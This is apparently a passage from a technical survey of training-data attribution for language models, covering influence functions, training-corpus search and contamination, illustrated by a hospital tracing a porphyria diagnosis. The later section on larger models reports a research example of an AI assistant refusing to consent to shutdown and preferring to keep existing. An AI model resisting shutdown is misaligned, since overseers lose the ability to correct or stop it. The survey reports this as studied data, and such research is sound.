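Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. They compared two approximate influence functions and a plain product of gradients with *representation similarity*, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal activity on them resembles its activity on the test case.

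With 20 harmless examples in the mixture, the three gradient methods picked a harmful example at least 92.5% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, they did so at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for representation similarity. On grammar exercises of ten types, the gradient methods matched the type 14% to 39% of the time, while representation similarity matched it 100% of the time. All the methods did well on arithmetic problems.

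These tests assume that the most similar examples taught the model its response, which favors methods that look for similarity. Li and colleagues partly checked this assumption by fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected. Those chosen by similarity worked better on two of three datasets. But examples that are good for teaching a skill may differ from those whose removal would have prevented the model from learning it. Relying on similarity is also risky for the hospital, because a biochemistry paper about porphyria resembles the diagnosis whether or not the model learned it there.

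The researchers offer several reasons for the failures. One is that with λ added, the Hessian's inverse may hardly differ from a constant, so the correction does nothing. Methods with and without a Hessian often scored alike, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test EK-FAC. They also argue that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but the harmfully tuned model complied with about 91% of harmful requests and the other with about 0.5%. This argument is weaker, because the influence formula depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance.

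### Recovering pretraining text

A fairer test first establishes by retraining that particular text taught the model something, and then checks whether the estimators can find that text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for GPT-2-style models trained from scratch:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separated the sentences that contain it from the rest of the corpus.
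2. They trained one model on everything and another without those sentences.
3. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. For each of these items, they ranked training sentences with every estimator and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The grammar models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item paired a correct sentence with a faulty one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model had to assign the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and their influence on the faulty one. They compared K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, with TrackStar and GradSim, a plain comparison of gradients. The table gives percentages for the largest model, and guessing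 would give 50% accuracy.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, pattern removed | K-FAC precision at 10 | TrackStar precision at 10 | GradSim precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7 | 44.5 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

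K-FAC came out ahead on every pattern, so the curvature correction seems to help, contrary to what Li and colleagues' results might suggest. BM25 keyword search perfectly found sentences with "himself" and similar words, because the faulty sentence differs from the correct one only in that word. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on the questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", an estimator might choose a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the boy. Some apparent misses may also have been correct. When the researchers checked their filter for questions by hand, it found only 62% of the relevant sentences, so others must have remained in the supposedly unrelated text.

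#### Facts

The researchers tested factual knowledge with 7,731 items, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above all the others in three different wordings. They limited the analysis to facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. That left 601 facts for the 5.6-billion-token model and 3,221 for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

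For each fact that the full model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence with both names in the fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points in the first model, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points in the Wikipedia model, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

Far more individual answers changed than these small drops show. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts, and the filtered model got 261 of them wrong, but it also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed. The researchers suggest that removing "Warsaw" can help a model choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because it makes a competing answer less likely. The experiment used a single seed and had no matched random removal for comparison, so some of the 261 losses may also have had causes other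 than missing support for the fact.

The filtered model still got 398 facts right, which recalls Nadkarni and colleagues' results. It may have learned these facts from sentences that used a name that wasn't on the filter's list, inferred them from other information, or guessed the most common answer.

The estimators then had to find the supporting sentences for the facts that the filtered model had lost. For the first model, at most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names, and for the Wikipedia model, at most 26% did. Choosing sentences at random would do far worse, since the Wikipedia filter removed only 1.2% of all sentences for all the facts together. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse, partly because the test subtracted each sentence's score for an incorrect statement from its score for the correct one. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany"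 from the score for "Paris is in France", for example, leaves BM25 with only the two countries to search for. BM25 did substantially better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten contained only one of the fact's names, and 19% contained both. In a further check, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Others stated the right relation but named the wrong place or no place at all, such as "capital of".

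If porphyria behaved like these facts, about two of the ten top-ranked sentences would mention both the symptoms and the disorder, and six or seven would mention only one of them. Those six or seven may still have influenced the model, for example by making a name more probable in general. But someone who took them for the source of the diagnosis would wrongly conclude that the model had inherited it. A reader could also easily miss that a model had inherited a diagnosis, because precision at 10 doesn't measure how many supporting sentences the estimator missed.

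There is some evidence that the scores reflect what the model learned and not just the topic. Precision was nearly always higher for items that depended on the removed text than for items the model had not learned, though the gap was small for reflexives and questions. These results come from models with at most 356 million parameters, and the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

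### Agreement between methods

Even small changes in how researchers compute an influence score can change the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared different ways of applying K-FAC to 16 test items per pattern. The method Grosse and colleagues proposed, which processes answers in batches, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the alternatives. Precision at 10 differed by no more than 6 points, so the top 10 results were similar in quality even where the overall rankings differed.

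Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, separate models that represent a text's meaning, or shared words. On average, rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds. Gradient methods had almost no correlation with methods that compare meaning.

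If two methods produce very different rankings, they can't both match retraining closely, although agreement between them wouldn't show that either is right. When two rankings have zero correlation with each other, the squares of their correlations with the ranking from retraining can add up to at most 1, so those correlations can't both be above about 0.71.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. They suggest that agreement on such pairs explains why different methods often perform similarly in practice. However, their test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each answer, so a method that exactly reversed another's order would count as predicting it perfectly.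 The hospital couldn't treat two such methods as interchangeable, because one would list the most harmful documents where the other listed the most helpful.

The researchers also read some of the top-ranked examples and found that keyword methods often matched repeated phrases in the prompts. Methods based on gradients or meaning sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends, although their subjects were unrelated. Similarly, patient notes about other rare diseases might outrank the porphyria chapter because they end with a similar kind of diagnosis.

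### Removing or rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank training examples by how much they were estimated to encourage or discourage declining unanswerable questions, then selected 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking. In separate runs, they retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting the answers while keeping the questions. They also retrained after random deletions as a control.

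Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers had much stronger effects and could make the models decline more or less often. Rewriting also generally worked better on influential examples than on random ones.

An experiment on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 82.5%, while deleting random ones lowered it to 80.6%. When the researchers instead rewrote the answers to encourage compliance, the score fell to 41.6% if they rewrote the first group and to 63.1% if they rewrote random examples.

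Removal worked better in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, where deleting influential sentences harmed grammar more than random deletion did in every comparison. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the examples Luo and colleagues left in taught the same behaviour as the ones they deleted. Their influence scores may also have been wrong, and the weak effect of deletion doesn't show which explanation is correct.

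The rewriting results suggest that influence functions can find examples that a developer could rewrite to change a model's behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from, because a rewritten answer teaches the model something new. Suppose the hospital replaced "porphyria" in the chapter with another disease, and the retrained model began to diagnose that disease instead. This would show that a model can learn a diagnosis from the chapter, but the original model might still have learned porphyria from the leaflet.

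## Searching the training text for the answer

The simplest way to find out whether the training data contained the porphyria diagnosis is to search for it. A search requires no gradients or retraining, and anyone can read the results. But it can miss a source that words the diagnosis differently, and the model may not have learned the answer from a document that states it.

### Exact matches

Researchers index the training text in advance because no program can read through trillions of tokens for every question. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches everything Ai2 used to train its OLMo models. The training data for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data.

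The index is a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. A program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 comparisons. If the phrase isn't there, the entries on either side of where the phrase would be show the longest opening part of it that does appear in the text.

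OLMoTrace uses this index as follows:

1. It finds the longest passages of the model's response that occur word for word in the training text, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of each passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long passages and rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, picking at random if there are more.
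4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 keyword search, using both the prompt and the response.

The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top five documents at an average of 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 3. Many of them therefore had little to do with the response beyond a shared phrase.

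OLMoTrace is poorly suited to the hospital's case because it searches for passages from the response, and the symptoms are in the prompt. Thousands of documents may contain "acute intermittent porphyria". OLMoTrace would pick ten at random and only then compare them with the symptoms, so it could easily leave out the specialist's chapter.

An exact match can also be a coincidence. When an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one line of the working word for word in the fine-tuning data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have copied it, but a model that can do arithmetic would write the same thing. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response.

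Exact search can cover even larger collections. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched 46 terabytes of web text using a compressed index less than half the size of the text. It found many test questions there, most of them alongside the correct answer.

### The same answer in other words

Changing one word breaks an exact match. In the retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, small differences like this kept near-duplicates from being deleted. Models from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters could still complete about the same share of the deleted passages. Near-copies are particularly common in computer code, where a model can copy a program and rename its variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, therefore first look for the 100 programs most similar overall,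 then compare short fragments of those programs.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) finds phrases even when some words have been replaced, added or left out. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar uses, and usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. The researchers looked for 2,564 test questions in a large web collection. Exact matching flagged 338, and the looser search flagged another 36, of which 29 were genuine matches. In 11 of the 29, only details such as the numbers differed. One question was to find the larger of two numbers given their sum and difference, and the web page had the same problem with other numbers, followed by the solution.

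Looser matching causes other errors. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also returns "olympics silver medalist", and a search for one kind of porphyria might return text about another. The program also compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it probably can't match "AIP" with "acute intermittent porphyria".

Comparing the meaning of whole passages finds far more matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) computed *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, for all of the fine-tuning data of Ai2's Olmo 3 and a random 1% of its pretraining data. For each problem in two programming tests, a language model then checked the training items with the most similar embeddings. The model found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition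 problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

An item counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. This definition is broader than a paraphrase and close to "plainly implies". It makes the MBPP result less surprising, because the exercises include common tasks such as flattening a nested list. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per problem, that error rate could produce a false match for almost any problem. However, about 40% of the MBPP candidates were judged duplicates, far more than that error rate would produce, and a second model rechecked the first one's choices.

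The filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data caught few of these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether a model learns anything from such duplicates. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, paired with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as with exact copies. It rose equally on the other half, so the model had mostly learned how to solve problems of this kind, perhaps partly by imitating Claude's reasoning. Under the definitions used here, a correct answer to a problem in the other half is a new inference, but a small one if the training data contains dozens of similar problems with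 solutions.

Translations are even harder to find by comparing words, yet models can learn from them, as in the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues. The hospital's translated leaflet might share no words with the diagnosis. Embeddings from a multilingual model are a better choice for this search because they could in principle place the leaflet near the English chapter.

### Stating a fact and changing the prediction

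A search can find several documents that name porphyria without showing whether any of them affected the model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared search with influence estimates on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. Their TrackStar method scored all 365 million passages of that text for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

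The researchers judged the results in two ways. They had a separate language model decide whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Gecko, in the table, is a search that uses embeddings.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
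|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the prediction. In a second test, on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state each fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

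Many of the influential passages supported a good guess at the fact. The top passage for Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa was about another man called Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The top passage for the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were plainly noise, such as a podcast about comics that was retrieved for the city where Cadillac began. As models got larger and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often.

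The extra training step is an imperfect test of where an answer came from. It measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, which is little if the model has already learned it well. TrackStar's gradients also predict the effect of such a step, so the test favours TrackStar. The result still shows that the documents that state the diagnosis may not be the ones that push the model towards it, and that a search for one kind will often miss the other.

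### Invented articles with known sources

Researchers can measure how often a search finds the right source only if they already know the source of each answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They further trained nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and variants of them, then asked the models short questions about the contents. They also wrote decoys, which kept an article's subject, name and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answers.

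The table shows how often a correct source appeared among the first ten results, as a percentage.

| Form of the question | Best of 11 existing searches | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
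| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The researchers picked the best existing search separately for each model and form of question, so anyone who had to choose one in advance would do worse. SteerFuse combines text similarity with the model's internal activity, but nearly all of its benefit came from text similarity. The trained ranker learned from other answers with known sources and treated the decoys as wrong. The hospital has no such answers for its model's pretraining data.

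The results also depend heavily on the search query. For plain questions to Llama 3.1, the best existing search found a source 33.3% of the time when it used both the question and the answer, and 4.3% of the time when it used the answer alone. The hospital should therefore search for the symptoms together with the diagnosis.

Every question in this test had a source, so the test can't show how often a search would return a convincing but false source for an answer that the model worked out. A ranking always has a top ten, even for such an answer. The researchers caution that a high rank doesn't establish that a document caused the response.

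### Scoring answers that match nothing

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, turn the search around and treat an output as novel if nothing in the pretraining text resembles it. They use embeddings to retrieve the 100 most similar chunks of training text, then compare these with the output in more detail. The score is

similarity of the output to its closest match ÷ similarity of human writing to its closest match,

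where the human writing comes from outside the training data. A score below 1 means that the output resembles the training text less than the human writing does.

The researchers applied this to small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models continued a text written by a person, their continuations were about as novel as the person's own, or slightly less novel. On factual questions, correct answers from models fine-tuned to follow instructions were often more novel than the reference answers.

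One of their examples shows that this may mean little. Asked what happens if you swallow chewing gum, a model without this fine-tuning answered that it isn't harmful, and its answer closely resembled the training text. The fine-tuned version warned of a digestive blockage, and its answer scored as highly novel. The researchers count both answers as correct, although they give opposite advice. The warning is also common, so producing it would have required little reasoning.

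The score can show that a model is reusing passages, and it is useful for comparing models or kinds of task, but it is much weaker evidence about a single answer. People mostly write about known facts, so text can resemble the training data less than human writing does and still contain nothing new. For example, if the hospital's model repeated a textbook diagnosis and added details about one patient, the answer as a whole might not match any training text. A diagnosis the model had worked out itself might still closely resemble a biochemistry paper about porphyria. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the embedding model and doesn't measure causal influence.

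### What finding a source, or finding none, is worth

If the hospital finds the specialist's chapter in the training data, the model could have learned the diagnosis from it. But the model may have retained nothing from the chapter, or derived the diagnosis from other documents. An ablation, which means retraining the model without the chapter, would test whether the diagnosis depended on it.

If the hospital finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to find a source. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a source exists, and r the chance that the search would find it. If the search never reports a false source, then after it finds nothing,

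probability that a source exists = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + 1 − p].

In the earlier illustration, a correct diagnosis raised the probability that a source existed from 50% to about 74%. If the search would find 70% of sources, finding nothing lowers that probability to 46%. If it would find 95%, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 12%.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data. A sample that size would have only a 1% chance of including a chapter that appeared once in the data, so finding nothing would barely change the 74%. Even if fifty copies were scattered at random, the sample would include at least one only about 40% of the time. Specialists who look for an earlier paper after a claimed discovery have a similar difficulty, since they rarely know how much of the relevant text they have covered.

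The hospital could estimate r by writing, say, twenty paraphrases and translations of the chapter, adding them to the searchable text and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds all twenty, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar sources. Real sources may be harder to find, because the people who wrote the test passages knew what the search was looking for.

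## Whether weak or widely spread influence is evidence of new inference

Suppose the hospital searches for a source of the porphyria diagnosis, finds none, and then computes influence scores. Thousands of medical documents have small positive scores, and none of the highest-ranked ones names the disorder. An inherited answer can produce the same scores, so they don't establish that the model worked the diagnosis out from everything it had read. Some of the best-known research on influence in language models nevertheless supports drawing that kind of conclusion.

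### Facts and arithmetic in two models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models could solve at least 80% of each kind of problem by writing out the steps.

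The researchers used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each for their influence on each response, including its written steps. They divided each score by the response's information content, −log P(response), to compare responses of different lengths. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contains 6.9 nats, so a document that raises its log-probability by 0.069 scores 0.01 per nat.

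Then they looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01%. They searched with keywords and a more capable model, and checked the matches by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted answers split between documents, such as "7 − 4 = 3" in one and "3 × 7 = 21" in another.

| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
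| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 5 million documents did contain some of the arithmetic answers. In a random part of them, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, all in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps, so the absence of those answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence.

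The same documents also tended to influence every question of one type. For example, a document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on another well. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. The researchers found 20 documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or equations. Eight of them accounted for all 51 appearances of such documents in the larger model's top-100 lists.

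Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, and the amount varied less from question to question. Both differences were greater in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents containing similar reasoning, and were not retrieving the answers. They call their results evidence rather than proof, and accept that models may still retrieve answers that appear often enough in the training data.

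If a model uses a learned procedure to correctly solve a slope problem whose answer is in no source, its answer is a new inference, though a very small one. The hospital's model would have done something comparable if it had reasoned from a faulty enzyme to porphyria.

One weakness is that the scores cover the whole response, including its phrasing. A document that teaches a model to write out arithmetic in steps could therefore outrank one that contains "7 − 4 = 3", even if the model had memorised that sum.

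The researchers tested the scoring method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. After they removed the 300 most influential examples from a small model's training set, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 23.05, compared with 22.15 after removing 300 random examples. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing influential examples also lowered accuracy on reasoning and reading questions more than random removal did. These tests support the method in general, but they don't show whether the pretraining documents it ranked highly taught the Cohere models to calculate slopes.

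### More abstract influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the influential training text became more abstractly related to the response as the models grew. In one example, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential text shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but was about subjects such as Anglican bishops and Israeli politics. For the largest model, the most influential text included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

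The researchers also translated the shutdown example into Korean and Turkish. The English text that had influenced the original had more effect on the translations in larger models.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of this research, explains how such results might distinguish copying from something more sophisticated. If a model were splicing together passages from its training data, the most influential text should express nearly the same thoughts as the response. Influential text related only by theme would suggest that the model had learned more general concepts.

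The influence was also spread over many documents. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of text sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. The researchers plotted scores for eight responses for the largest model. No sequence had an influence above 1, and scores above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 10%, were rare. The researchers conclude that the model learned these responses from many sequences together.

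Other results in the same paper make the models look less sophisticated. For simple factual questions, such as how economists measure inflation, the top 100 sequences often contained the answer regardless of the model's size. Influence also fell to almost nothing when the researchers reordered a training sequence so that the key phrases related to the response came before those related to the prompt. If the same holds for diagnoses, text that names porphyria and then lists its symptoms would do little to help a model name the disease from its symptoms. A model with a general understanding of the disease should be able to use the text in either direction.

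Abstract influence also doesn't rule out an inherited answer. A larger model is better at learning from text that is worded differently or written in another language, so it could inherit the diagnosis from the translated leaflet. The leaflet would then have a high score even though it shares almost no words with the response.

### Related experiments

No other team seems to have repeated the comparison between facts and reasoning on another model's pretraining data. The closest study is probably *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), in which Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used TrackStar to find which parts of the pretraining data supported social and scientific reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Scores for single documents were too noisy to show this, so the researchers added up the scores within 576 categories, each pairing one of 24 topics with one of 24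 formats. Social and scientific reasoning depended on different kinds of text, and the contrast was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge.

They then checked the results with unlearning. Making the model forget influential topics, such as literature for social reasoning, lowered the relevant test scores more than making it forget random text from the same topics. The effect also appeared in two other models, though the influential topics varied with each model's training data. This is partial evidence that a signal too weak to see in single documents can be real across a category. It doesn't show whether those categories contained the answers to the test questions.

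Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, studied fine-tuning instead, training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 mathematical and 75,000 programming examples. The most influential examples for mathematics were mostly mathematical, but programming examples also helped, which fits the importance of code in the Cohere models. Ruis and colleagues had found that one source of code, the question-and-answer network StackExchange, was about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the pretraining data overall.

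Kou and colleagues also used their scores to change another model's fine-tuning data, replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. That model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers because the competition has 30 problems. Its score on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

### How an inherited answer can look the same

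The simplest reason an inherited answer might show weak, spread-out influence is that many documents contain it. In the earlier calculation, each of the fifty copies of the porphyria passage had almost no leave-one-out effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves an extreme version of this. It divides the training data into groups and assumes that a model handles a group correctly if it was trained on at least one example from that group. If every group has at least two examples, every example's leave-one-out effect is exactly zero.

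The paper also considers *Data Shapley*, a method that adds examples in random order and credits each with the improvement it makes when added. In a group of m examples, only the first one added makes any difference, and each is equally likely to be first. Each therefore gets 1/m of the credit on average, so each of the fifty copies gets 2%. Data Shapley at least gives the copies some credit, but all fifty scores are still small, even though the model certainly inherited the answer.

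*Integrated Influence* (2025) traces the difficulty to information that examples share, which stays in the data when one of them is removed. One partial remedy is to estimate how documents interact. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of documents. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, this predicted the effect of removing groups much better than earlier influence methods.

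#### Weak influence and spread-out influence

The Cohere experiments give a reason not to treat spread-out influence as a sign of reasoning. In the larger model, influence was weaker for reasoning questions than for factual ones, but it was less spread out, with the top documents accounting for a slightly greater share of the positive influence.

Influence can be both weaker and more concentrated, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the positive influence on a factual question adds up to 100 units, with 20 from the top 1% of documents. For a reasoning question, it adds up to 40 units, with 10 from the top 1%. The top documents have half as much influence on the reasoning question but account for 25% of its total, compared with 20% for the factual question.

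Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They found that some factual answers appeared several times in the top 500 documents, which supports this. If they're right, widely spread influence could be more typical of memorised facts than of reasoning, and the hospital would be drawing exactly the wrong conclusion. But the difference in spread may also be noise, because for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

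#### Documents outside the sample

The researchers scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed a document that supplied an answer, as could Spiesberger and colleagues, who searched a 1% sample. The researchers also left out the fine-tuning data, which could contain worked problems of the same kind.

Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample. The influential documents they found were clearly relevant, and the same ones helped with many questions. They also doubt that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their reasoning is persuasive for arithmetic, which appears all over the web, but much less so for a rare disease. The hospital's model might well have learned about porphyria from a handful of documents.

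The factual questions show roughly how often this method misses a source. For the larger model, the top 500 documents didn't contain the answer to 70% of them. The model correctly answered when the Beinecke Library opened, a date that a model can hardly work out. The 70% isn't exactly the rate for inherited answers, because the researchers chose the factual questions so that the model got half of them wrong. Still, when a question requires recall, the top documents clearly often lack the answer.

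#### Noise and generic text

Errors in the scores can also make influence look weak and spread out, since an estimator that misses the right document will rank others in its place. The effects of removing single examples are so noisy that Mlodozeniec and colleagues could detect them only by averaging many training runs. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining data, including the one on the Cohere models, didn't verify that the top-ranked documents had the property that mattered for the answer. However, independent errors would not repeatedly rank the same documents highly across slope questions. Noise is therefore a better explanation for a missing source than for the shared influence in the Cohere models.

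Shared influence could instead come from generic text, which helps a model with almost any response of a certain form. To test this, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but didn't require reasoning. A document's influence on one control question mostly didn't predict its influence on another. They attribute most of the correlation between the real reasoning questions to the procedure for solving them, and some to how the models laid out the steps.

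The hospital could run a similar check by scoring the same documents for their influence on other diagnoses, such as appendicitis and gout. If the documents that rank highly for porphyria rank just as highly for these, the model probably learned from them how to write a diagnosis, not which one to choose.

### Attribution decay in image models

In August 2026, Dai and Gifford reported in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that a single training example has less influence on any given output of an image generator as the training set grows. They call this *attribution decay*.

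They studied *diffusion models*, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Retraining a model to test each training image would have taken far too much computation, so they built *diffusion ensembles*. Each ensemble consists of several diffusion models, called components, trained separately on different parts of the data. At each step, the ensemble averages its components' predictions.

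The researchers divide the data so that they can remove any part of it without retraining. For example, with four components, A, B, C and D, each of six artists' pictures can go to a different one of the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. To remove the artist in AB, the researchers switch off A and B and use only C and D. Every other artist's pair includes C or D, so at least one component trained on their work is still in use. The method needs few components. If each artist's work goes to ten of 20 components, there are enough combinations for 184,756 artists.

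The researchers then regenerated an image from the same starting noise with each artist, person or single picture removed in turn. The *counterfactual radius* is the largest distance between the original image and these new versions. A small radius means no single removal changed the image much. Switching off components could also disturb the average for reasons unrelated to the missing artist, so a small radius is probably more informative than a large one.

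Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, whether the images were compared pixel by pixel or by content. It also shrank when all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist were removed.

Several further tests make it unlikely that the method itself caused the decay:

- They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, which included one for every possible removal from sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
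- They divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that each removal took away about 1% of the data whatever the size of the training set. The radius still shrank as the set grew.
- They trained ensembles for the same number of passes through small and large training sets, and found the same pattern.

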